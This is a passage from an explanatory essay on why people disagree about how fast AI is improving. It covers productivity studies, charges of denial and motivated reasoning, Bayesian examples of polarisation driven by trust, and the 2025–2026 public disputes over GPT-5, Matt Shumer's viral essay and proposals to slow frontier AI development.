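Records of finished work are another way to check for gains. Epoch AI studied 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated how many hours of engineering effort their daily output represented. The share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of output rose from 7.3% in late 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch warns that this doesn't prove AI caused the rise, because it doesn't know how long the work would have taken an engineer without AI.

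The evidence since the first trial suggests a speed-up of unknown size. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, reasonably concludes that the original slowdown is still valid for its setting but does not settle whether AI tools slow experienced developers today.

### How much weight personal experience deserves

Personal experience is good evidence that a model can do a particular thing. If an agent fixes a bug and the program then works, the model can fix at least some bugs of that kind. A failure is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because a different product or a second attempt might succeed, but it is still good evidence of how reliable the product is for that user.

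Experience is much less reliable when people have to imagine what would have happened without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. METR thinks people may use AI for extra jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. A researcher who builds one in one hour instead of eight saves seven hours only if she would have built it without AI.

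Knowing about this problem may make people more careful. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the view that their estimates were more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. METR examined the claims of seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

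Judging the pace of progress is even harder because it also requires an accurate memory of older models, and people's reference points change. Someone who wants a better answer can save a few dozen real tasks, try them on each new model, keep the answers, and grade them without knowing which model produced them. Even then, a lawyer who did this would learn only how fast AI was improving at her kind of legal work, and she would still have to decide whose measurements to trust for mathematics or computer security.

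## Whether denial and motivated reasoning explain the disagreement

Some writers accuse people who doubt AI's progress of denial, meaning that they have seen enough evidence but don't want to accept it. Critics of AI answer that their accusers often profit from AI. Each side is accusing the other of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that serves a wish, fear, interest or loyalty rather than accuracy. The accusation may well be true of many people on both sides, but it is very hard to prove, because honest people who trust different sources can disagree just as much.

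### The charge of denial

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI and began working on neural networks in 1989, argued in late 2025 that commentators who call AI a bubble and its output "slop" are in denial. In VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, he wrote that AI was in fact improving at a surprising pace. He thinks the denial is the first stage of grief over the prospect that "we humans may soon lose cognitive supremacy", and he calls the talk of a bubble "a societal defense mechanism".

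Rosenberg has warned about superintelligence for over a decade, and he argued the case against AI in a public debate, according to Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI and XR* (2026), so he is not simply a promoter of AI. He worries that people who doubt AI's power won't prepare for its dangers.

His evidence mixes different kinds of progress. He cites Google's Gemini 3 as an impressive leap, a McKinsey finding that 20% of organisations were already getting tangible value from generative AI, and a Deloitte survey in which 85% had increased their AI investment in 2025. Only Gemini 3 is evidence about capability. The investment figure reflects what firms hope AI will do, and firms also invest heavily during bubbles.

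In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three forms of what he calls denialism in the American press.

| Claim that Mounk calls denialism | His reply | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| AI is incompetent | In most fields, AI now rivals all but the most gifted people | Capability |
| AI is only a "stochastic parrot" that repeats patterns in text | AI can change the world however it works, and human thought may rest on patterns too | The nature of AI |
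| AI won't affect the economy much | Large changes take time because organisations have to adapt | Effects |

Mounk considers the claim that AI is incompetent the purest form of denial, because he thinks anyone who has used a chatbot can see that it is wrong. He compares people who dwell on AI's remaining failures to a man at the circus who watches an acrobat ride a unicycle along a high wire while juggling burning torches and playing the violin, and complains that the acrobat is no Paganini.

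The economic claim doesn't belong in the same category. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capabilities may advance rapidly and still expect slow effects. Mounk's reply to the economists is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, since he says regulation and the interests of doctors have kept AI from changing medicine much. He also concedes that the promised productivity gains had not arrived. He differs from them mainly about how long the delay will last, which is a prediction about the future and so can't be a case of denial.

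Mounk thinks AI is underhyped, but he admits that he finds it hard to act on that belief, and most articles in the magazine he runs don't mention AI. His case suggests a simpler explanation for some of the apparent indifference: people may accept that AI is advancing quickly but have no idea what to do about it.

Rosenberg's version, in which society as a whole is in denial, fits the polls badly. Quinnipiac found far more Americans surprised by AI's speed than disappointed by it. Majorities in other polls say it is moving too fast, which suggests they don't believe it has stalled. Fear doesn't reliably lead to disbelief either. Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky are among the people most frightened of AI, and they think it is powerful and improving quickly.

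The grief theory is also hard to test. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* treats every stage as a response to losing cultural beliefs about what intelligence is and whether only humans have it. If doubters are in denial, angry critics are in the next stage, and enthusiasts have reached acceptance, then no reaction to AI could count against the theory.

### How critics answer the charge

Emily Bender replies that refusing a project is different from denying a fact. She points to activists who oppose large data centres, unions that resist automation imposed on their members, and artists who object to companies using their work, none of whom needs to believe that AI has stopped improving.

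The business professor Ethan Mollick asked critics to try as hard as they could to make AI work before giving up on it. Bender answered that it wasn't her job to test companies' products for them. That is a fair reply to a demand for free labour. But critics also make factual claims about what models can't do, and somebody has to test those claims, so a critic who won't do it has to rely on other people's results.

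She and others also complain that Rosenberg doesn't identify any deniers. The lawyer Richard Stevens writes in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* that Rosenberg's essay for the website Big Think attributes several sceptical remarks to pundits without naming any of them. Readers therefore can't check whether these people rejected good evidence or had reasons for their doubts. Mounk does better by naming the writer Jia Tolentino, who condemned AI in *The New Yorker* and said she had never used ChatGPT.

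Stevens also distinguishes denialism from denial, which Rosenberg treats as the same. Denialism is the systematic rejection of established facts, whereas denial is a common psychological reaction to something frightening. Claiming that AI systems never improve would be denialism. The claim in 2025 that AI progress was slowing was different, because researchers were still arguing about how to measure the pace. Stevens says the label "poisons the well" by discrediting people in advance so that nobody listens to their arguments.

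Rosenberg and Stevens can both be accused of motivated reasoning. In *The rise of AI denialism*, forum user C C (2025) posted excerpts from Rosenberg's Big Think essay, and a commenter replied that the head of an AI company had an obvious conflict of interest. Stevens writes for a centre that describes human exceptionalism as an enduring truth, so he has a reason to hope that machines won't match people. Neither fact is evidence about how fast AI is improving.

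### Motives on every side

In a joint essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of Boston University faculty and students with differing views on AI, look for motives in both camps. They think AI executives probably believe their own predictions, though they stand to benefit enormously if others do too. They also think writers, artists and academics have become less careful about which arguments against AI they accept, because the technology threatens their income and status. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who said asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

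Kumar and colleagues borrow the philosopher Dan Williams's idea of a "marketplace of rationalizations", in which commentators supply the arguments an audience wants to hear in exchange for attention. An anxious critic therefore doesn't have to invent arguments. The same market can also serve people who want to hear that AI will soon cure diseases or make them rich.

| Group | What they could gain or lose | Conclusion this might favour |
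|---|---|---|
| Heads and staff of AI companies | The value of their shares, new investment | AI is advancing quickly |
| Organisations that work to prevent AI disasters | Donations, influence | AI is advancing quickly |
| Writers, artists and academics | Income, professional status | AI is overrated |
| People who fear for their jobs or for human control | Peace of mind | AI is overrated |
| Commentators and forecasters | An audience, a reputation for having been right | Whatever they said before |

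The last column of the table is much less certain than it looks. An illustrator who fears for her income might play down AI because she hates the idea of being replaced, or exaggerate its power because she wants a law to protect her. A frightened person may avoid thinking about the danger or think of nothing else. An executive may want investors to believe progress is unstoppable and regulators to believe it is under control. If the same motive can push people in either direction, an opponent can always find a motive to explain whatever a person believes.

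The wish to have been right affects skeptics and believers in fast progress in the same way. Gary Marcus has warned that deep learning was hitting a wall, and the AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario. Each has a public position to defend when a new model comes out, whereas someone with no published forecast can change her mind without anyone noticing.

Kumar and colleagues insist that a person's motive for making an argument doesn't refute it. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. People with a stake in a question also tend to know a good deal about it. A translator has reasons to want machine translation to be bad, but she is also one of the few people who can tell whether it is. The group therefore spends most of its essay on the critics' arguments, rejecting some and taking others seriously.

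The essay also mentions that many critics have used only models that are several years out of date, which could explain their views without assuming a motive. People can also underestimate a change because they never knew how hard the problem was. A programmer learns early that computers don't understand informal language, so she finds a chatbot astonishing. Someone who already thought search engines and phone assistants understood what he typed may see only a slightly better version of them.

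### What motivated reasoning is

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants to reach a particular answer. Accusations of motivated reasoning are almost always about directional goals.

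Kunda's main point was that people can't believe whatever they like. They accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. The bias comes in when they search their memories for evidence. A student who wants to believe he will do well remembers more of his successes than his failures, and may work out a theory of why his personality suits academic work. He thinks he has been objective because he doesn't notice what he left out, and he might have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion on another day.

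Because AI's capabilities are uneven, people can find real evidence for either case. An investor can recall a solved mathematical problem, while a worried copywriter recalls an invented quotation. Kunda's account predicts that people will often accept an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence clearly supports it. Motivated reasoning should therefore influence answers to vague questions, such as whether AI is "really" getting smarter, more than judgments about whether it can now pass a particular test.

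People also reason more carefully when they want to be accurate. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, participants who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. This helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence. If AI commentators respond the same way, scoring their forecasts will improve their thinking only if they know about the scoring while they are still reading the evidence. Wanting to be accurate did little to reduce some errors, including hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had known it would happen.

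### Why it is hard to prove

Psychologists have objected since the 1970s that the results of experiments on motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. People might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raise a similar objection to more recent work on politics. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, they argue that the two standard experimental designs often can't isolate the effect of a motive.

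In a design called Outcome Switching, all participants read about a study with the same methods, but the researchers vary whether its result suits the participant's politics. Applied to AI, half of a group of sceptics might read that an AI tool made programmers 20% faster, and the other half that it made them 20% slower. If the sceptics rate the study's methods as worse when the tool helped, they may be protecting a belief they like, or they may simply find that result more surprising. It is sensible to look harder for mistakes in a surprising study. A chemist who reads that water boiled at 60°C in an open pan at sea level will suspect the thermometer, whatever she wants to be true.

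The other design, Party Cues, keeps the information the same and changes who endorses it. Sceptics might trust a benchmark score less if it comes from OpenAI than if it comes from METR. That could be hostility towards OpenAI, or a reasonable view that a company is less reliable when reporting on its own product.

In both designs, people who believe something because they want it to be true respond much like people who believe it because of past evidence, so a researcher who sees only their responses can't tell the two groups apart.

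*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can read the same report and change their views in opposite directions without motivated reasoning. For example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. Both reason correctly from their different beliefs about which colour each man is playing.

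Jern and colleagues used the same idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Afterwards both groups were more confident in their original views. The original researchers saw this as bias. But suppose each participant thought that most experts disagreed with her and that researchers tend to find what they expect. She would then blame the unwelcome study on the experts' bias, and trust the welcome one more because it went against that bias. With the probabilities Jern's team uses, a supporter who was 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime becomes about 88% sure, and an opponent goes from 20% to about 12%.

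A reader who thinks most AI researchers are enthusiasts could treat evidence about AI in the same way. She would discount a study in which AI helped programmers and pay close attention to METR's finding that AI slowed them down.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results can't rule out that participants thought like this. When they simulated random sets of beliefs for the kinds of problem that allow divergence, people moved apart in only about 5% to 12% of cases.

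### How trust alone can push people apart

Company announcements are an obvious case where the third fact is the honesty of the source. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both think there is a 50% chance that AI progress is fast, and then an AI company announces a record score. They agree on how likely such an announcement would be in each situation:

| Kind of company | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
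|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Given to hype | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An honest company announces records mostly when it has set them, while a company given to hype announces them often regardless, and slightly more often when progress is slow because it has more to cover up.

Ruth and Daniel disagree only about the company. Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that it is honest, and Daniel thinks there is a 10% chance. If h is the chance of honesty, the calculation has three steps:

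1. The chance of an announcement if progress is fast is 0.8h + 0.6(1 − h). For Ruth this is 0.78 and for Daniel 0.62.
2. The chance of an announcement if progress is slow is 0.2h + 0.8(1 − h). For Ruth this is 0.26 and for Daniel 0.74.
3. Because both started at 50%, the new probability of fast progress is the result of step 1 divided by the sum of both results.

Ruth's confidence in fast progress moves to 0.78 ÷ 1.04, or 75%, and Daniel's moves to 0.62 ÷ 1.36, or about 46%. They are now 29 points apart, although they started with the same opinion about AI, saw the same announcement and followed the same rule. With these numbers, anyone who puts the chance of honesty below 25% should become less confident in fast progress after hearing of a record.

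More announcements widen the gap. The next table assumes that the company stays either honest or prone to hype throughout and that the pace of progress doesn't change.

| Records announced | Ruth's probability of fast progress | Daniel's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 75% | 46% |
| Two | 86% | 40% |
| Five | 90% | 26% |
| Ten | 90% | 14% |

In the long run, Ruth's belief in fast progress settles at 90% and Daniel's at 10%, matching the trust each started with. A steady run of announced records fits an honest company in a fast-moving field as well as it fits a company that exaggerates in a slow-moving one, so Ruth and Daniel can't tell from the announcements which is true.

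A tester they both trust could bring Ruth and Daniel closer. Suppose that after the first announcement, an independent organisation reports a strong result that has a probability of 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Ruth's confidence that progress is fast would rise from 75% to 92%, and Daniel's from 46% to 77%. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report matter because they left readers who already distrusted Anthropic with little new evidence they could check for themselves.

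The example doesn't show that every sceptic or enthusiast is reasoning well. If Daniel takes an announcement as weak evidence against fast progress, he has to take silence as evidence for it. By the same arithmetic, a period without an announcement should raise his probability of fast progress from 50% to about 59% and lower Ruth's to about 23%. Sceptics break the rules of probability if they read every record as hype and every quiet month as proof of a stall, as do enthusiasts who take a record as progress and silence as a sign of even greater progress in secret.

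The philosopher Kevin Dorst makes the general version of this point in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. In the standard theory of rational belief, a person's current opinion should equal the average of the opinions she expects to hold later. If she can already predict that next year's news will make her more sceptical, she should be more sceptical today. Real people can often predict which way their opinions will drift, for instance when they choose whom to spend time with. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that differences in trust can't make this drift rational under the standard theory. But he argues that the theory is wrong and that predictable polarisation can be rational.

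It is easier to apply this test to oneself than to an opponent. If a person knows what she will say about the next model before it comes out, its release can't be the reason for her view.

### What experiments have found

*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether opinions about AI affect how people judge its reasoning. Participants rated the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by an AI model and one by a person. The researchers didn't tell them which was which, but at least 90% guessed correctly. One group of 80 had been taught logical reasoning beforehand, and another of 49 had not.

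| Group | Average rating of AI text | Average rating of human text | Rated AI text lower | Rated AI text higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instruction | 3.46 | 3.78 | 55% | 31% |
| Without instruction | 3.56 | 4.20 | 53% | 16% |

People who preferred one text tended to praise everything about it and criticise everything about the other. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI influenced their ratings. That may be right, but the AI text may also have been worse. It cited made-up studies, and some readers who rated it highly praised its use of evidence. Because the experiment used only one text of each kind, it can't separate a bias against AI from a correct judgement of a poor essay. A stronger test would give everyone the same text and tell a random half that a person wrote it.

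The training barely changed the AI text's ratings but lowered the human text's. Untrained readers may have given the human writer too much credit, or the training may have made readers stricter with the livelier human text.

*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) is more relevant to the idea that people play down AI because it makes them feel inadequate. The researchers asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. Each participant read that either a colleague or ChatGPT helped, with or without being asked. Participants then rated how much the helper made them doubt their own competence, which the researchers call self-threat, and how useful they expected the help to be.

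| Helper | Self-threat | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 5.79 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.31 |
| Colleague, unsolicited | 2.83 | 5.44 |
| ChatGPT, unsolicited | 2.70 | 5.08 |

When people had asked for help, they found it more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague. Unsolicited help was about equally threatening from either. People who felt more threatened expected the help to be less useful, by 0.27 points for each extra point of self-threat. In a second experiment, with 571 workers and an imaginary AI assistant for presentations, the drop was 0.28 points.

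Rosenberg's theory would predict this on a small scale. In the second experiment, an unsolicited offer raised self-threat by 0.46 points compared with requested help. Each point of self-threat was associated with a drop of 0.28 in expected usefulness, so the added threat accounts for about 0.13 of the total drop of 0.25, or roughly half. But the researchers controlled what kind of help people read about, not how threatened they felt. People who already thought the assistant was useless may have found its offer insulting for that reason. The participants were also judging an imaginary situation, and they rated whether help would make them more productive, not how capable AI is.

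In 2017, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that when the correct reading of data threatened people's politics, those who were good with numbers showed more bias than those who weren't. They gave Americans a table of figures and asked what it showed. For some, the figures were about whether a skin cream worked, and for others they were about gun control. The obvious reading of the table was wrong. Suppose 225 of 300 patients who use a cream get better, compared with 85 of 100 who don't use it. The cream seems to work because 225 is the larger number, but only 75% of the patients who used it recovered, compared with 85% of those who didn't. Kahan's explanation is that skilled people use their skill selectively, and look for a second reading mainly when they dislike the first.

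If the same were true of AI, technical training would make people better at defending their side but no more likely to agree. But later studies of a different subject give the theory much less support. Researchers showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans the same figures about responses to COVID-19 such as lockdowns, vaccines and masks. They had predicted politically motivated reasoning but found no evidence of it, even among people who were good with numbers. Participants seemed to rely instead on what they already believed.

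Other work on COVID-19 found that people with stronger reasoning skills held fewer false beliefs, whichever party they supported. In the United States, those skills were associated with greater polarisation in one survey but not in another. Scepticism about the disease was strongly associated with distrust of liberal-leaning news outlets, and the researchers suggested that people disagreed partly because they got their information from different sources. Ruth and Daniel disagree for a similar reason.

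In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan also warns against using the theory to attack people who disagree. He says that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning, and that a person who sees it only in her opponents may be showing it herself.

These experiments concern the quality of an essay, the usefulness of an assistant, and political questions. None of them measured beliefs about how fast AI is improving, and people's attitudes to AI can be quite separate from their views of its pace. Americans generally expect less good from AI than experts do, yet many were surprised by its speed. LEAP's finding that most panelists barely changed their forecasts doesn't settle the matter either, because it could reflect stubbornness or a well-founded view that little had changed.

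Economists who study political beliefs use an experimental design that avoids much of the difficulty, and researchers could apply it to beliefs about AI. They would ask each participant to estimate a figure, such as the best model's 50% time horizon, by choosing a number she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. They would then show her a message saying that the true figure is higher or lower than her estimate. The message would come from a source that is either always right or always wrong, and she would have to judge which.

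The participant considers "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, so she can't learn from the message whether the source is reliable. If she trusts the source more when it says "lower", her earlier beliefs about AI can't explain the difference. Researchers could compare novelists with employees of AI companies. If the novelists trusted "lower" more and the employees trusted "higher" more, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning about AI's capabilities. Researchers could repeat the test with a question about the rate of improvement to see whether the motivated reasoning extends to beliefs about pace.

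### Is it denial to change the standard?

People who accuse sceptics of denial often complain that sceptics keep changing what counts as intelligence. Rosenberg says sceptics reserve qualities such as creativity and emotional intelligence for humans. Some critics say real creativity requires inner motivation. He finds this circular because it defines creativity by how people experience it and ignores whether the result is original or useful. But a critic who has always thought that creativity involves wanting to express something hasn't changed her standard. She uses the word differently from Rosenberg, and better model output won't settle which use is right.

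Chess is a clearer example of a standard that changed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, who was shaken by a move that seemed to show human intuition. Many people had thought that playing chess at that level required intelligence. They changed their minds after the match, with good reason, because Deep Blue played by calculating enormous numbers of positions and could do very little else. A machine can evidently play chess well without the general intelligence that such skill may indicate in a person.

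Mounk uses chess to challenge the sceptics further. Deep Blue calculated its moves, whereas a language model predicts a fitting move from patterns in past games, which he thinks is closer to how a champion plays. Someone who dismissed Deep Blue because it only calculated, and now dismisses language models because they only match patterns, ought to say what kind of process would satisfy her. If she can't, she may be ruling out any machine in advance. One of Mounk's readers, a programmer who works on AI, did at least argue about what the standard should be, replying that people learn rather little by rote and that the comparison with the brain is part of the hype.

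Researchers who build benchmarks often change standards, and nobody accuses them of denial. When models saturated MMLU, researchers moved on to harder tests and applied them to every model, without denying the earlier gains.

Sceptics are right to replace a test when models have memorised the answers, provided they explain what was wrong with the old test and apply the new one to people as well. It is unfair to change the test only when a model passes, without checking whether people could pass the new one. Sceptics can make a similar mistake when they fault a model for errors that people also make. A model that invents a source has failed, but whether it is less reliable than a person depends on how often the person gets things wrong.

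Changing the standard can hide progress. Suppose a model scores 40 on a scale where an observer thinks real intelligence starts at 60. A year later a newer model scores 55, but she has raised her standard to 75. She can truthfully say that AI is still 20 points short, and may conclude that nothing has changed, even though the score rose by 15 points. Her new standard may be better, but to judge the pace of progress she has to apply the same standard to both models.

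Enthusiasts, by contrast, can lower the standard. Someone who promised human-level AI by a certain date can choose an easier definition when the date arrives. A system that fell short of LEAP's demanding definition of AGI could still meet a looser one.

It helps if people say in advance what would change their minds, as Narayanan did when he told Cotra what kind of personal assistant would shift his view. Anyone who thinks he has since changed his standard can compare his current standard with what he said then.

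## How claims about progress divide communities

Arguments about how fast AI is advancing can divide people over facts or values, or simply split them into groups that dislike each other. Two sisters who run a translation agency, for example, disagree about facts if one expects AI to do most of their work within two years and the other expects it to take ten. If they agree on two years, they could still disagree about values, with one wanting to retrain the staff and the other wanting to sell the business. Better forecasts of machine translation won't help much if the sisters dislike each other so much that they have stopped speaking.

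People who say the AI debate has polarised often don't specify whether they mean that beliefs have moved apart or that hostility has grown. Three disputes since August 2025 involved both kinds of division, to different degrees.

### What Sacks concluded from GPT-5

Two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the investor David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that no single AI model was likely to dominate the rest.

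The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted David Sacks's whole post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that the people he calls doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were starting to specialise. He added that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

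Sacks and Cowen both thought the most extreme scenarios had become less likely, which is a narrower claim than the headlines about AI hitting a wall. Sacks praised "strong improvement" across the leading companies and said the situation could change. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5.

Sacks's evidence concerns the gap between companies rather than their speed, and companies that are close together may all be advancing fast. A small gap does count against the idea that one company has already pulled away. But in the scenario he describes, a company pulls away only once a model can do much of the work of improving itself, and few people thought any model could do that in August 2025. A small gap before that point is weak evidence about what would happen after it.

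People worried about AI safety feared that officials would draw a much broader conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that policymakers had learned how fast AI was moving by seeing steadily better models, and that this launch might have undone much of that understanding. Mowshowitz quoted Dave Kasten, who said that many people in Washington who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. Kasten also described people who knew only the model they had started using at home because their employers barred them from some others.

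The launch probably did not change policy. The *Financial Times* cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant. Mowshowitz shares the fear of complacency but rejects the idea that the launch caused it. He points out that the administration had already struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates and that Sacks had long described the AI race in terms of market share. On that reading, GPT-5 gave officials a new argument for a policy they already favoured. The launch may have had more influence on people who had no position yet, but Kasten's anecdote is weak evidence of that.

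### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay on his blog and then on X. *Fortune* republished it as *Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided* (2026). In that version, he asks readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed strange. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. Shumer thought AI had reached the stage at which such warnings still seem overblown.

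The essay spread very widely, though it is hard to say how many people read it. A *New York Magazine* interview, *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), reported 73 million views two days after the essay appeared on X, but cautioned that X's figures aren't always reliable. The technology writer Om Malik gave over 75 million in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), and Losey (2026) gave more than 80 million in *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think*. All three figures come from X, so they aren't independent, and X counts a view when the post appears on somebody's screen. Malik was sure that very few people had read all 5,000 words.

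Several published replies accepted Shumer's claim about capability. Losey agreed that something big was happening, but wanted people to combine faster AI with human judgement. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could complete complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed. They said this was the only thing Shumer had got right, and called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

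A columnist at The Information objected that Shumer wanted to reach people who don't follow AI but published his essay on a site where few people's parents would see it. The columnist also thought that comparing AI to a pandemic that killed 7.1 million people was a poor way to encourage anyone to use it. Malik thought the episode was mostly about spectacle.

These writers hardly disputed Shumer's claim about how fast AI was improving. They disagreed with him about how alarmed readers should be, what readers should do and how to inform them responsibly. A handful of replies can't represent the response to such a popular post, and other readers may have rejected the claim about capability as well.

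### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

By the summer, employees of AI companies were publicly discussing how to slow down. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) reported on 28 July that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter. A later copy of the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

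The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow development, so a person could sign without thinking it was time to do so.

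Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". He did not ask companies to stop training models. He proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among AI companies, and international cooperation.

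Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace of AI development should be slower, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Musk was once a vocal critic of Anthropic.

President Trump rejected the idea within hours. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

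Other critics questioned the companies' motives. In Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors who were catching up. He also thought talk of dangerous AI was useful publicity before the companies sold shares to the public, and he doubted that existing systems were AGI. Sacks, who had left the White House in March, told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier," and said they should slow down by themselves if their unreleased models were really dangerous.

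Chinese commentators were suspicious for a different reason. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global decisions about the technology.

Trump's objection rests partly on the claim that a slowdown would give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this risk is smaller than many people think, because Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. They learn from the outputs of American models and adopt methods that have already worked elsewhere. By its estimate, Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

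Chinese companies therefore gain about seven months by following American companies closely. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to learn from older models, and the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk predicts that restricting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. All of this depends on an uncertain estimate of how much Chinese companies gain by following. Evidence could help settle the size of that gain, but not how much risk a country should accept to stay ahead.

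Amodei also disappointed people who are more worried than he is. He published a second essay on 30 November, and Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China allows. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international agreement. If those failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

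Amodei also says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which its good practices push other companies to do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence too, which makes its rivals race, and that its best practices are still badly inadequate.

Amodei, Lifland and Mowshowitz all think AI is improving very quickly. They disagree about how dangerous that is, whom to trust and what would be lost by slowing down.

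### How an estimate becomes a side

Claims about how fast AI is advancing often imply a view about policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and writes that AI is advancing "at a lightning pace". A reader who accepts the comparison is close to accepting that ordinary lawmaking is too slow.

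According to a Lawfare article critical of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AGI within a few years, governments could justify drastic policies if AGI were three years away. They might nationalise AI companies, keep out foreign researchers or ban some large models. People who would hate those measures have a reason to look for faults in the forecast, just as people who want strict regulation have a reason to resist news of a slowdown. A policy's drawbacks don't affect whether a forecast is true, though it is sensible to ask for strong evidence before nationalising a company.

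Nobody in these disputes tested whether dislike of a policy changed people's estimates of the pace of AI progress. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving everyone the same evidence of rapid progress, telling half of them that it calls for strict regulation and half that it calls for tax cuts for AI companies, and then asking them all how fast they think AI is improving.

Social media and news outlets may also push people towards the extremes. Morris argues that they favour extreme and negative stories, which would explain why people hear less from those who expect gradual change. She cites three studies. William Brady and colleagues (2017) found that tweets on subjects such as gun control spread about 20% further for each additional word that was both moral and emotional. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2021) found that people shared posts about the opposing political party roughly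 twice as often as posts about their own. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect in news headlines, where each extra negative word raised the share of readers who clicked by 2.3%.

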